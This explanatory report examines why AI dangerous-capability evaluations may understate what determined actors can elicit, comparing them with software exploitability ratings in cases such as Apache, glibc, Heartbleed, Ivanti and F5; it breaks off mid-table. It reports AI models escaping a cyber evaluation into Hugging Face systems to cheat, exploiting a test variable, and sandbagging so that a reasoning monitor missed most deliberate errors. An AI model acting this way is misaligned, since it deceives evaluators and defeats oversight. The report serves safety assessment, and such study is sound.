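# Why dangerous capability evaluations may underestimate what determined actors can elicit

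## What do capability evaluations and exploitability ratings claim?

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, things that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into a computer network or making a biological weapon. AI companies run these tests before releasing a model, and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) run their own. The results influence whether a company releases the model, to whom, and with what protections. A finding that the model lacks a dangerous ability depends partly on the model and partly on how hard the testers tried. People with more time, better tools or more money may get further with the same model.

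Software security has had a version of this problem for decades. A vulnerability is a flaw in software that might let an attacker do something the software should prevent. Many vulnerabilities never become working attacks, and an organisation with hundreds to fix wants to know which ones will. So experts give flaws an exploitability rating, which is a judgment of how likely somebody is to turn the flaw into an attack, or how easy that would be. An expert who gives a flaw a low rating is predicting that other people will fail to exploit it, just as a tester who reports that a model can't help anyone build a weapon is predicting that other people will fail to get that help. The prediction is a false negative if attackers exploit a flaw that experts had rated unlikely to be exploited, or if a model turns out to have a capability that testers had reported absent.

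### How a capability evaluation runs

*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, breaks an evaluation into four steps. Testers first choose a measure of the risk. They then build a proxy task, which resembles the dangerous activity or contains easier parts of it. Next, they elicit the model, meaning they work to get its best performance on the task. Finally, they extrapolate from the proxy to the danger itself. Companies usually compare the score with a threshold tied to a published safety framework. OpenAI's framework requires stronger protections for a model that reaches either of its two levels, High and Critical.

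The biology tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released in September, follow this pattern. They concern a novice who uses the model to create a known biological threat. OpenAI hypothesizes that such a person would get stuck on laboratory work, especially the tacit knowledge that people learn at the bench and rarely write down. One proxy is a set of 322 questions about virology experiments that have gone wrong, supplied by the nonprofit SecureBio. Each question comes with four to ten statements, and the model gets credit only if it picks every true one and no false ones. Human virologists averaged 22.1%. OpenAI set its threshold at 31%, roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, and Astra scored 55.78%. OpenAI counts Astra as above the threshold on three of its four tests of this kind, and treats the model as High in biology as a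 precaution.

That chain relies on a lot of judgment. Answering troubleshooting questions differs from doing laboratory work, and 31% is the level of a strong expert, not the point at which a novice becomes dangerous. OpenAI's description of the threshold as "indicative" seems right.

*Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, calls tests like this one bottleneck assessments because they check for a skill the attacker would need to succeed. With less effort, a developer can also compare the new model's benchmark scores with those of an older model that it has already judged safe. The most demanding design simulates a large part of the threat. Novices carry out a stand-in for the real work, some with the model and some without, and the testers compare how many in each group succeed.

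None of this helps if the testers picked the wrong threat. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's commitment to make "a compelling case" that it has mapped the most likely and consequential combinations of actor, attack path, missing skill and harm. The paper marks the developer down for not explaining how it would make that case.

Elicitation can involve more or less effort. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists the usual techniques. Testers can write prompts that push the model to plan, give it a command line or internet access, generate many answers and keep the best, or have several copies of the model criticise one another. They can build a scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a procedure for working in many steps. Fine-tuning changes the model itself by training it further on chosen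 examples. Testers normally set a token budget, which limits how much text the model may read and write during one attempt and serves as a measure of compute.

A single score doesn't show those choices. Some testers therefore publish a capability curve, which plots the score against the compute they allowed. Others report a time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. AISI caps its time horizon tests at 2.5 million tokens per task so that it can compare old models with new ones. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* acknowledges that the cap "understates what frontier models can do".

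### From a bug report to a functional exploit

The process for handling software flaws is more settled. The finder, often a researcher and lately often an AI model, reports the flaw privately to the software's maintainers. The flaw gets a public identifier, called a CVE number, and the vendor or an outside analyst rates its severity, usually on the CVSS scale from 0 to 10. Some vendors also forecast exploitation. Microsoft, for example, labels flaws by how likely it thinks they are to be exploited. The maintainers release a patch, and users install it in their own time. Large organisations can't install every patch at once and tend to start with the flaws that look worst, so a low rating can leave a flaw open for longer.

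The rater often has to decide before anyone has published a working attack. By then there may be a proof of concept, an input that triggers the flaw by making the program crash or hang. *Expected Exploitability* (2021), a study on predicting which flaws would get working attacks, distinguishes this from a functional exploit, which achieves the full security impact of the vulnerability. A crash alone causes denial of service, meaning the system stops working but the attacker doesn't control it. Remote code execution is far worse because it lets an outsider run chosen programs on someone else's machine. The study found that using proofs of concept to predict functional exploits produces many false positives.

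A benchmark called ExploitBench scores each stage between crashing a program and controlling it. It gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine inside Google's Chrome browser. OpenAI describes 16 checkpoints in five tiers. The model has to reach the faulty code, trigger a crash or other visible misbehaviour, build small tools for reading and writing limited parts of memory, extend them to the whole process, and finally take over what the processor runs next. Government testers in Britain and the United States used ExploitBench in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

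ExploitGym, a set of 869 challenges, is stricter than ExploitBench. It gives the model an input that already triggers the bug and awards credit only for code execution. A model that often makes partial progress but rarely achieves code execution would score fairly well on ExploitBench and very poorly on ExploitGym, so it matters which benchmark a report quotes.

### Capture-the-flag tasks and cyber ranges

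Capture-the-flag tasks are one of the two main forms of cyber evaluation for AI models. The model has to find and exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden piece of text called the flag. The flag makes scoring easy, but each task tests a skill in isolation. Ghanem (2025) explained in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that public challenges of this kind were too simple and unrealistic for advanced systems and poorly represented defenders' monitoring.

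A cyber range is a simulated network of machines, services and vulnerabilities, which experts arrange so that an attacker must get through one stage to reach the next. AISI's range "The Last Ones" has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to takeover of a company network, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports that Anthropic's model was the first to finish the range, in 3 of 10 attempts. Ranges are easier than real networks in some respects. AISI noted in July 2026 that its ranges had no active defenders or defensive tools, and that the model was not penalized for setting off alerts.

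By December AISI had built harder ranges. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes one with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models solved it in every completed run, but the older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it.

### What a success proves and what a failure leaves open

Testers need only one example to show that a model can do something, but to show that it can't, they would have to try every way of eliciting it, which they never do. Similarly, one working exploit proves that a software flaw is exploitable, but failing to find one in a month doesn't prove that it isn't.

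OpenAI's statements about Astra's hacking ability in August and September 2026 illustrate the difference between the two kinds of claim. The Critical level in cybersecurity covers, among other things, a model that can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and write functional exploits for them without human help. On 7 August, OpenAI wrote only that it "cannot rule out" this level (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). By 1 September, it had concluded that Astra had reached it (*Path to Astra*, 2026). Part of the evidence was a browser attack, for which experts gave Astra a goal, the source code and standard tools, then supervised without helping. After 29 hours, Astra had a working chain of exploits against a build that turned out to lack some production protections. It needed another 12 hours to adapt the chain to the official release.

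Irregular, an outside security lab, tested Astra on other targets. The model solved 86 of 226 challenges in real software and hardware, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. These findings don't contradict OpenAI's, because the targets differed, but a reader who had only Irregular's result could easily have concluded that the model couldn't break into well-protected systems.

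The reasoning fits in one line of mathematics. Call a "method" the whole package of prompts, tools, scaffold, fine-tuning, token budget and number of attempts. Let T be the set of methods the testers tried, and let M, the measured capability, be the best score that any of them produced. Let S(a) be the set of methods open to some actor a, and C(a) the best score that a could get from them. If the actor can do everything the testers did, then T lies inside S(a). The best result from a larger set can't be lower than the best result from a part of it, so

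M ≤ C(a)

provided that the measured successes are real. The elicitation gap for that actor is the difference, C(a) − M. The inequality says nothing about how big the gap is. It could be zero, and it could be enormous.

For software, M is the furthest stage that the rater or the author of the proof of concept has reached, and C(a) is the furthest an attacker can get. Ratings differ from evaluations in that raters mostly say "unlikely", a forecast that a single exploit doesn't refute. Checking such forecasts requires many of them and a record of which flaws attackers later exploited, and that record has errors too.

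Success on an evaluation does not always demonstrate the capability being tested. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but OpenAI suspects that the score is inflated because the flaws were public and Astra may have seen them in training. On one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, recalled a different one from memory, and used it to get code execution. OpenAI then built a second set from flaws disclosed after Astra's knowledge cutoff, and Astra still did much better than its predecessor. In a protein-binding test, early versions of Astra worked out how many correct answers to expect from a variable in the test environment with "single_true" in its name.

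*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the most striking case. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a cyber evaluation, got into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, and took information that helped them cheat on the test. A score obtained that way is weak evidence of how well the models can do the intended task, although the break-in itself took considerable skill.

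Evaluation scores can also be too low because of sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance by the model or its developer. When OpenAI instructed Astra to sandbag on questions about dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When Astra was also told to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions it had deliberately answered wrong. These tests show that Astra can sandbag when instructed, but not whether it is inclined to do so.

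### The gap depends on the actor

A novice with a chatbot subscription types questions, often can't tell whether the answers are right, and runs into the company's safeguards. Professional testers usually get more out of the model. They may have permission to fine-tune it or access to a version without safety training. In that case T no longer lies inside S(a), the inequality doesn't apply, and the gap can be negative. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, accept that testers can probably outdo amateurs, but add that this advantage lasts only as long as the company can stop others from stealing the model.

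A skilled criminal group knows its trade, can write its own scaffold and check the output, and may keep the model working on a valuable target for weeks. It can also fine-tune an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters the developer has published so that anyone can run and modify it. A state could add more compute, specialists in the relevant field and perhaps a stolen copy of a closed model. Barnett and Thiergart point out that outsiders can't estimate the most a state could elicit, because the relevant information is classified.

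Testers sometimes try to imitate the stronger actor. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), at OpenAI, fine-tuned the company's open-weight model gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. It still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below its High capability level. This is stronger evidence of the model's limits than prompting alone could give, at least for actors with roughly that team's skills and budget in 2025. Redwood Research argues that a red team (people assigned to attack a system or to draw dangerous behaviour out of it) can stand in for an adversary only if it is at least as capable as that adversary.

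Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report that outside evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time. If such a team finds nothing, it has learned only that its own members did not succeed with the methods and effort they used. Developers' promises can be limited in a similar way. The framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* commits the company to checking that a model will stay below the thresholds unless there are surprising advances in "widely accessible" enhancements. That wording covers methods the public can use but not those a well-funded group has developed for itself.

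### Capability, safeguards and harm

What a model can do, what its safeguards permit and what harm would follow are separate things, but people regularly mistake a measure of one for a measure of another.

Refusals cause much of the confusion about what evaluation scores measure. One of OpenAI's biology tests has 60 questions about tacit knowledge and a threshold of 80%. Astra scored 63.33%, but it had refused to answer many of the questions. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a success, the score rose to 90%. The true figure lies somewhere between the two, so the lower score reflects Astra's willingness to answer as well as its ability.

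AISI avoided this in the Zero Energy tests by using models with their cyber safeguards disabled, and it warns that the results therefore don't reflect how the models behave in public use, where safeguards are on. Safeguards need their own tests. OpenAI found that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in one set of attempts to trick it into forbidden cyber assistance, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates measure resistance to that particular set of tricks, not hacking ability.

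A functional exploit causes harm only if someone uses it. *Expected Exploitability* set out to predict the development of exploits but not their use, because use depends on many other factors. In biology, more steps separate capability from harm, since an attacker also needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill. CSIS describes a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. In a separate trial, 153 participants worked in a laboratory, and AI models from mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether they completed the multistage work.

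## Which software bugs were judged unexploitable and then exploited?

In each of these five cases, capable engineers examined a real flaw, concluded that attackers could do little with it, and were wrong. We chose the cases because the judgment failed, so they show how such errors happen but not how often. Measuring the error rate would also require counting the low ratings that proved correct.

Three of the five flaws are buffer overflows. A program sets aside a block of memory, called a buffer, for incoming data, and an overflow writes past the end of it. Often the program crashes, but if the excess data overwrites something the program relies on, an attacker may be able to control what it does next. Programs keep short-lived data on the stack, including the address to return to when a routine finishes, so overwriting that address can make the program run code the attacker chooses. Longer-lived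 data goes on the heap, where the program also keeps records of which blocks of memory are free. A rater assessing an overflow mostly has to judge whether an attacker can do more than crash the program.

### Apache's chunked encoding, 2002

The Apache web server ran more than 63% of active websites in May 2002. It accepted uploads in chunks, each preceded by its size. A visitor could state a size so large that Apache misread it as a negative number, which passed the check on buffer size. Apache then tried to copy at least two gigabytes of data into a small buffer on the stack.

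*Remote Compromise Vulnerability in Apache HTTP Server* (2002), by Internet Security Systems' research team, X-Force, announced the flaw on 17 June. X-Force had confirmed that attackers could exploit it on Windows but thought success on most Unix systems "unlikely". In a follow-up the same day, the team said that a two-gigabyte copy would run off the end of the stack, and the operating system would then stop the program. Only a server with more than two gigabytes of stack beyond the buffer could avoid this. X-Force called that memory layout "an impossibility" and argued that there could be no exploit without it.

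The Apache Software Foundation (2002), which maintains the server, similarly wrote that on 32-bit Unix systems the overflow would only crash the process handling the request, although it thought 64-bit systems were probably exploitable. Red Hat investigated its own Linux-based web server and concluded that attackers couldn't use the bug to gain remote access.

Two days after the announcement, a hacker group called GOBBLES published a working exploit for Apache on OpenBSD, a Unix-like system. In *Remote Apache 1.3.x Exploit* (2002), the group wrote that it had adapted the exploit to convince the "experts" that they were wrong. A second version, released as *Ending a few arguments with one simple attachment* (GOBBLES, 2002), also worked on FreeBSD and NetBSD. By then the Apache Software Foundation had withdrawn its statement about 32-bit systems and credited GOBBLES with disproving it (*Remote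 exploit for 32-bit Apache HTTP Server known*, 2002).

Ben Laurie (2002), who analysed the exploit for the foundation, explained why the server didn't crash. On the BSD systems, the copying routine can work backwards, moving a few leftover bytes before the rest. An attacker could make those bytes overwrite the stored length of the copy. When the routine read the length again, it got a number just under 64 kilobytes, which is big enough to overwrite a return address and small enough to stay within the stack. X-Force was right that a two-gigabyte copy would crash the server, but it hadn't considered that the length might change during the copy.

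The exploit probably took longer to write than the two-day gap suggests. Dyck (2002), in *A Bad, Bad Situation*, reported that GOBBLES claimed to have spent two months on research and to have had an exploit since November 2001. If the second claim is true, the attack was seven months old when the experts judged it unlikely. X-Force later warned that the exploit "may have been in use in the underground for some time", as quoted by a mailing-list critic writing as security curmudgeon (2002). GOBBLES also claimed to have attacks for Linux and Solaris, but the code it had published by 24 June included settings only for the BSD systems. The published code therefore didn't refute Red Hat's finding, and Laurie could not see how a Linux attack would work.

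Within two weeks somebody had written a worm, a program that spreads by itself, to attack Apache on FreeBSD. The known damage was small. Lemos (2002), in *Apache worm barely squirms*, reported that one company had an infected server and that several antivirus experts had seen almost no sign of the worm.

### A single zero byte in glibc, 2014

A bug in glibc, the standard C library on most Linux systems, gave the attacker much less to work with. While converting text between character sets, glibc put a file extension one position too far along and wrote a single byte past the end of a buffer on the heap. The byte was always zero, and it landed in the records that the memory allocator keeps between blocks. The allocator had consistency checks, known as hardening, to catch such damage.

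Tavis Ormandy of Project Zero, Google's team for finding flaws in widely used software, raised the bug on a public mailing list in July and suspected that attackers could exploit it. Florian Weimer (2014), of Red Hat's product security team, replied on 21 July, "How likely is that?" and added that the hardening "should catch that these days." Ormandy (2014) answered within hours that an exploit was "quite definitely possible" and nearly finished.

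Eight days later, in a discussion of the patch, Weimer still assessed the bug as "not exploitable" but added that Ormandy disagreed and "is usually right." Ormandy then described how damage to the allocator's records could lead to control over other memory. That explanation persuaded Weimer about 32-bit systems the same day, before anyone had published an exploit, and he wrote of them, "I don't know why I disregarded them." By mid-August, Ormandy reported that everyone in the discussion seemed convinced that the bug was exploitable on 64-bit systems too. John Haxby of Oracle, who had first reported the bug in 2005, recalled in the same thread that nobody had mentioned security at the time.

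A few developers agreed, but that didn't produce a fix. On 25 August, Ormandy published the exploit and complained, in *CVE-2014-5119 glibc __gconv_translit_find() exploit* (2014), that people had "largely dismissed" the issue and lowered its severity. According to the bug record that McAllister (2014) opened at Red Hat, the glibc maintainers removed the faulty feature within a day, and Red Hat shipped updates on 29 August. Ubuntu's *CVE-2014-5119* (2014) records a rise in severity from medium to high in response to the new research.

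The detailed account by Chris Evans (2014), who wrote the exploit with Ormandy, makes Weimer's doubts look reasonable. A colleague first built a practice problem around the same kind of flaw, and the team solved it. The real target, a standard Linux program that runs with administrator rights, was much harder, and Evans headed this part of the account "Despair". The stray byte made the allocator look for a record at an address that Evans couldn't control and that ordinary programs may not touch, so the target crashed. Two other ways of using the byte looked blocked, and a third seemed to need a sequence of events that Evans couldn't readily arrange.

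Evans solved the problem with an unrelated bug, a memory leak in the target program. He used it to fill so much memory that the forbidden address was replaced by one holding data the attacker controlled. The hardening was also incomplete. The allocator properly checked its main list of free blocks, but a second list, for large blocks, had only debugging checks, which the Fedora version of Linux left out of its released software. The finished exploit gave an ordinary user administrator privileges. It failed about one time in eight, which hardly mattered because the user could run it again within seconds.

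The exploit only worked for an attacker who already had an account on the machine, and Evans chose 32-bit Fedora because it would be easier to exploit. The exploit was harmless on most supported versions of Ubuntu because the name of one directory happened to have an even number of characters. Ubuntu expected there to be other ways to exploit the bug, but knew of no attacks on its users as of 28 August. The clearest harm was the delay, since about six weeks passed between Ormandy's report and the fix.

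### Heartbleed and the private keys, 2014

Heartbleed was a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library for websites. A visitor could send a short message, claim that it was long, and receive up to 64 kilobytes of whatever lay after it in the server's memory. Security teams knew that this could reveal passwords and login cookies, but they weren't sure whether it could also reveal a server's private key, which a site uses to prove its identity. Anyone with the key could impersonate the site, so if keys could leak, virtually every affected service would have to replace its certificates.

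Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites, heard about the Heartbleed bug early and spent much of the next 12 days testing it. Cloudflare's *Answering the Critical Question* (2014) used the layout of memory to argue that the bug might not expose a server's key. The web server software NGINX loads its key when it starts, so the key sits at a low address. Requests arrive later and get higher addresses. Heartbleed reads upwards from the request, away from the key.

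The engineers tested the argument by modifying NGINX to print the address of every incoming request, and they never saw one lower than the key's address. They also searched gigabytes of leaked memory and found no private key. They concluded that stealing keys from most NGINX servers was "at least extremely hard and, likely, impossible".

Cloudflare acknowledged that tests like these can't prove that stealing a key is impossible. It began replacing its customers' keys, and on 11 April it put a deliberately vulnerable server online and invited the public to steal the server's key.

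The first success took about nine hours. Sullivan's *The Results of the CloudFlare Challenge* credits it to Fedor Indutny, a software engineer who had sent at least 2.5 million requests. Ilkka Mattila of Finland's National Cyber Security Centre succeeded fifty minutes later with about 100,000 requests, and two more people had succeeded by the next morning. Cloudflare had rebooted the server before the first success and thought at the time that this might have exposed the key.

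After studying the winners' methods, Cloudflare found that the original key was where the engineers had said, but that OpenSSL also made temporary copies, during its calculations, of one of the two large prime numbers the key is derived from. Those copies stayed on the heap, among the buffers that held requests, until something overwrote them. One prime is enough to work out the whole key. A winner's account in Light Blue Touchpaper's *Heartbleed and RSA private keys* supports this explanation, since one of the two primes turned up in the leaked data and the other stored parts of the key never did.

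Cloudflare's experiment was also poorly suited to detecting the leak because its test server ran on a local machine and got little ordinary traffic. The more encrypted traffic a server handles, the more of these leftovers an attacker can reach. The public server was busy, receiving more than 75 million attacks over five days, and 14 people or teams got the key.

The winners also searched the data differently. Most checked whether each block of the right length was one of the primes, for example by dividing it into the site's public key. Rubin Xu, a doctoral student at Cambridge, used a mathematical method that rebuilds a key from fragments, and he needed only the first 50 blocks of leaked memory. Cloudflare then estimated that a dedicated attacker could get a key within two hours. It later called the bug "easy to exploit" and said it had replaced over 100,000 certificates.

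### Ivanti and F5, 2025 and 2026

The people who disproved the first three judgments published their work. For two more recent flaws, the vendors learned of their mistakes because attackers were already breaking into customers' systems.

Ivanti Connect Secure is an appliance that lets employees reach a company network from outside, so it usually faces the open internet. It had a buffer overflow, but attackers could write only digits and periods to the buffer. Attackers typically want to write memory addresses and instructions, which can contain any of 256 byte values, so a limit of eleven characters seems very restrictive. In a statement carried by The Stack, Ivanti said it had evaluated the flaw and "determined" that it was not exploitable for remote code execution. It also hadn't considered the flaw serious enough to count as denial of service.

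Rapid7's *Ivanti Connect Secure CVE-2025-22457 exploited in the wild* (2025) quotes Ivanti's label for the flaw, "product bug". Ivanti fixed it in an update on 11 February 2025. As SecurityWeek reported, Ivanti issued no CVE identifier or public documentation for the flaw, so customers had no particular reason to install the update quickly.

Mandiant's *UNC5221 Exploits Ivanti Connect Secure Zero-Day to Deploy TRAILBLAZE and BRUSHFIRE* dates the first known attacks to mid-March. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, attributes them to an espionage group with suspected links to China. It thinks the group probably found the flaw by studying the February update, according to a copy of its analysis in the vulnerability database GCVE. An attacker can locate a flaw by comparing the software before and after the fix. The group then worked out, "through a complicated process", how to use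 the flaw to run its own code.

Ivanti disclosed the flaw on 3 April, 51 days after fixing it. SecurityWeek's *Chinese APT Pounces on Misdiagnosed RCE in Ivanti VPN Appliances* gives its severity as 9 out of 10. The attackers had installed hidden backdoors in the appliances of what Ivanti called a limited number of customers. The February update fixed the flaw for customers who had installed it, but there was no fix for an older product, Pulse Connect Secure, because Ivanti had stopped supporting it at the end of 2024.

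Rapid7, a security company, then built its own exploit, which took about four business days from an initial crash. Rapid7 wrote that vendors have to judge a bug's impact with the people they have, while state-sponsored groups can put a lot of time and expertise into one valuable target. The four days are not a fair standard for judging Ivanti, because Rapid7 already knew that somebody had succeeded, and Ivanti's engineers had no such reason to keep going when they first assessed the bug.

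In October 2025, F5 disclosed a flaw in BIG-IP Access Policy Manager, which large organisations use to control who can log in to their systems, and classified it as a high-severity denial of service. In March 2026 it reclassified the flaw as remote code execution by an attacker with no login, and SecurityWeek's *F5 BIG-IP DoS Flaw Upgraded to Critical RCE* gives the new severity as 9.3. Attackers were already exploiting the flaw, and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, gave federal agencies three days to fix their systems.

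Cybersecurity Dive attributes the change to "new information" that code execution was possible when a customer had set up an access policy on a virtual server, but it doesn't describe F5's original analysis. The engineers may have seen a crash and investigated no further, or tested a different configuration. We don't know, so this case is weaker evidence about reasoning than the other four.

The F5 case is better evidence of how a rating affects patching. F5's October update had fixed the code-execution problem too, so anyone who had installed it was protected. Nearly half a year later, the Shadowserver Foundation, a nonprofit that scans the internet for weaknesses, still counted more than 17,000 vulnerable addresses. Benjamin Harris, who runs the security company watchTowr, told Cybersecurity Dive that the original label "didn't immediately signal urgency" and that many administrators had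 probably prioritized the flaw accordingly. Some of those systems would have stayed unpatched under any label, so F5's mistake doesn't account for all 17,000.

### Where the reasoning went wrong

| Flaw | First judgment | What it missed | Who refuted it, and how soon | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apache, 2002 | Code execution "unlikely" on most Unix systems | The length of the copy could change partway through | GOBBLES, in 2 days | A worm that barely spread |
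| glibc, 2014 | Memory hardening should stop it | Gaps in the hardening, and 32-bit systems | Project Zero; Weimer agreed in 8 days, public exploit in 5 weeks | About 6 weeks from report to fix |
| Heartbleed, 2014 | Theft of private keys probably impossible | Temporary copies of a prime number | Members of the public, in about 9 hours | Over 100,000 certificates replaced, work already under way |
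| Ivanti, 2025 | A product bug, with no code execution | Digits and periods were enough | A suspected state group, about a month after the fix | Break-ins at a limited number of customers |
| F5, 2025–26 | Denial of service only | Code execution under one configuration | Attackers; reclassified after about 5 months | Attacks on customers, total unknown |

Several of these judgments began with a correct observation. A two-gigabyte copy runs off the stack, Cloudflare's stored key was out of reach, and Ivanti's buffer accepted only digits and periods. The engineers then concluded that no route existed because one was blocked, which doesn't follow. In the notation of the first section, they had shown that the methods in T fail and drew a conclusion about S(a), the larger set of methods open to an attacker.

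X-Force already knew that a guaranteed crash didn't rule out exploitation on Windows. A two-gigabyte copy causes a fault there too, but in the same message the team called the flaw "easily exploitable" on that system, because Windows kept the addresses of its crash-handling routines on the stack, where the overflow could reach them.

The judgment in the glibc case depended on a mitigation, which is a defence that makes flaws harder to exploit without removing them. Weimer assumed that the allocator's checks covered this kind of damage, but they covered only most of it. The checks were still worth having. Evans had to find a second bug to get past the obstacles, and thought that full checks on the second list would have complicated the exploit significantly. Such a mitigation is a good reason to expect fewer and slower attacks, but not to call a flaw harmless unless someone has checked what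 it leaves uncovered. The same caution applies to an AI developer who relies on a model's refusals to keep a dangerous ability out of reach.

Cloudflare's mistake was subtler, because it had run real experiments and described them honestly. How much a failed attempt should reassure anyone depends on how likely the attempt was to succeed if the flaw was exploitable. Let p be the probability, before testing, that an exploit exists, and let d be the probability that this particular team would find it if it did. After the team fails, the probability that an exploit exists is

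p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

Suppose, for illustration, that a bug has a 50% chance of being exploitable before a team tests it. If the team would find an exploit for an exploitable bug nine times out of ten, its failure to find one lowers that chance to about 9%. If it would find one only two times out of ten, the chance is still 44%, and the team has learned very little. Cloudflare's engineers had gigabytes of data and evidently thought they were likely to find an exploit if one existed, but they were unlikely to because the server was quiet and they were searching for the wrong thing. More data from the same server wouldn't have helped much. An AI tester who runs a model a thousand times with a poor scaffold has the same problem.

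A team can fail even when it has a working exploit. Dyck installed a fresh copy of OpenBSD in 2002 and ran GOBBLES' second exploit against it, first with the supplied settings and then with its automatic search. Both attempts failed, although other OpenBSD users reported success. If Dyck's test had been the only one, it would have seemed to support X-Force. Evans could likewise have stopped at "Despair" and truthfully reported that several serious attempts had failed.

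These bugs were therefore exploited in large part because people kept trying, and those people had reasons to. GOBBLES wanted to embarrass the experts, Project Zero wanted a fix, and Cloudflare had set the public a challenge. The group that attacked Ivanti's customers presumably wanted what was on the customers' networks. An engineer sorting through bug reports has less reason to spend weeks on one that looks harmless.

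After the glibc work, Evans wrote that software security has a long history of "proclamations of non-exploitability that end up being neither advisable nor correct", and that the time spent arguing about them would be better spent shipping fixes. That was good advice for the maintainers of glibc, since the fix was small and the feature hadn't worked for years. But an administrator who can't install every update at once still needs exploitability ratings. Cloudflare published its best judgment, that the keys were probably safe, and replaced them anyway, so being wrong did its customers little harm.

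## How accurate are exploitability ratings, and how often are they revised?

The five failures above are individual cases, but researchers and vendors have also compared large numbers of ratings from three systems with what attackers later did. CVSS rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10. Microsoft's Exploitability Index is an expert forecast of whether attackers will exploit the flaw. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) gives a statistical probability that they will do so in the next 30 days.

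In Microsoft's published results, every counted error was an overestimate, so the record doesn't support the idea that experts usually rate flaws too low. But overestimates are much easier to count. A high rating looks wrong as soon as the forecast period ends without an exploit appearing, while a low rating looks wrong only if somebody exploits the flaw, other people notice, and whoever tracks the errors is still counting them.

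### CVSS and the consistency of its users

To score a flaw under CVSS version 3.1, an analyst chooses a value for each of eight metrics. Four describe what an attack requires: where the attacker has to be, what conditions outside the attacker's control must hold, what privileges the attacker needs, and whether a user has to do something such as open a file. A fifth, called Scope, records whether the damage can spread beyond the vulnerable component. The other three cover the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. A fixed formula turns these values into a score. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are rated High, and scores of 9.0 or above are rated Critical.

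The CVSS formula does not account for how likely anyone is to attack. FIRST, the industry association that maintains CVSS, tells users not to treat the score as a measure of risk, but many do. Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2019), in *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)*, give the example of the payment card industry, whose rules required companies to fix every flaw that scored above 4.0.

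Analysts also disagree about the metrics. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 196 CVSS users with an average of 6.5 years' experience with the system. For each of five common flaws, about 60% rated Scope as unchanged and about 40% as changed. "If you ask 10 people for their opinion you get 10 coin tosses," one participant wrote. Years of experience with CVSS made no measurable difference to how well participants followed the official guidance. Knowing the documentation helped, but 30% had never read it.

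Nine months later, 59 of these users rated two of the same flaws again, and 68% of them gave at least one flaw a different severity. Of the 118 repeated ratings, 51 (43%) changed. The researchers had chosen two of the four retest flaws because users had disagreed about them, and the other two were weaknesses that some participants didn't consider vulnerabilities. The rate for ordinary flaws is therefore probably lower.

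The retest measured how consistent the ratings were. Wunder and colleagues didn't compare them with later attacks, so the retest can't show whether they were too low. Of the 51 changes, 27 went up and 24 went down. An inconsistent analyst will score some flaws too low, but this study gives no reason to think that analysts lean in that direction.

### EPSS and the flaws it misses

Jacobs and colleagues designed EPSS to estimate threat, which CVSS does not do. Their 2019 version estimated the chance that attackers would exploit a flaw within twelve months of its publication. It used 16 variables, such as who made the software and whether anyone had published exploit code, and was simple enough to run in a spreadsheet. They fitted it to 25,159 flaws, of which attackers had exploited 921, or 3.7%. Later versions use machine learning on many more variables, forecast exploitation over only the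 next 30 days, and produce new scores daily. The latest, version 5, came out on 15 June 2026 and covers more than 318,000 flaws.

Someone using EPSS to plan repairs picks a threshold and fixes every flaw that scores above it. Precision and recall measure how well this works. Precision is the share of those flaws that attackers went on to exploit, so low precision means many overestimates. Recall is the share of all exploited flaws that scored above the threshold, so low recall means many false negatives. Lowering the threshold raises recall and usually lowers precision.

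Empirical Security, a company whose staff helped create EPSS and which sells support for it, publishes both kinds of figures. Its *Introducing EPSS v4* reports that version 4 reached a precision of 47% at a recall of about 75%. A company could catch the same share of exploited flaws by fixing everything with a CVSS score of 7 or more, but it would have to fix half of all published flaws, and attackers would use only about 6% of those in the next month. *EPSS V5 Is Here* gives version 5 a single ranking score of 0.633, up from 0.514 for version 4 on the same data. Random guessing would score about 0.025 and a perfect model 1. That is a clear improvement, but a single ranking score can't be converted into precision and recall at a particular threshold.

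An independent test gave much weaker results. In *Ties at the Top*, Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026) took flaws published between 17 March and 31 December 2025 and reconstructed their EPSS and CVSS scores as of 30 days after publication. They excluded flaws that CISA had already put on its public list of exploited vulnerabilities, then took the top 5% under each system, or 1,919 of 38,368 flaws. Over the next 180 days, CISA added 40 of the 38,368 to its list. The top 5% under EPSS included 16 of those 40 and the top 5% under CVSS included 5, while 21 were in neither group.

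| Rule for choosing flaws to fix | Flaws selected | Precision | Recall | What counted as exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
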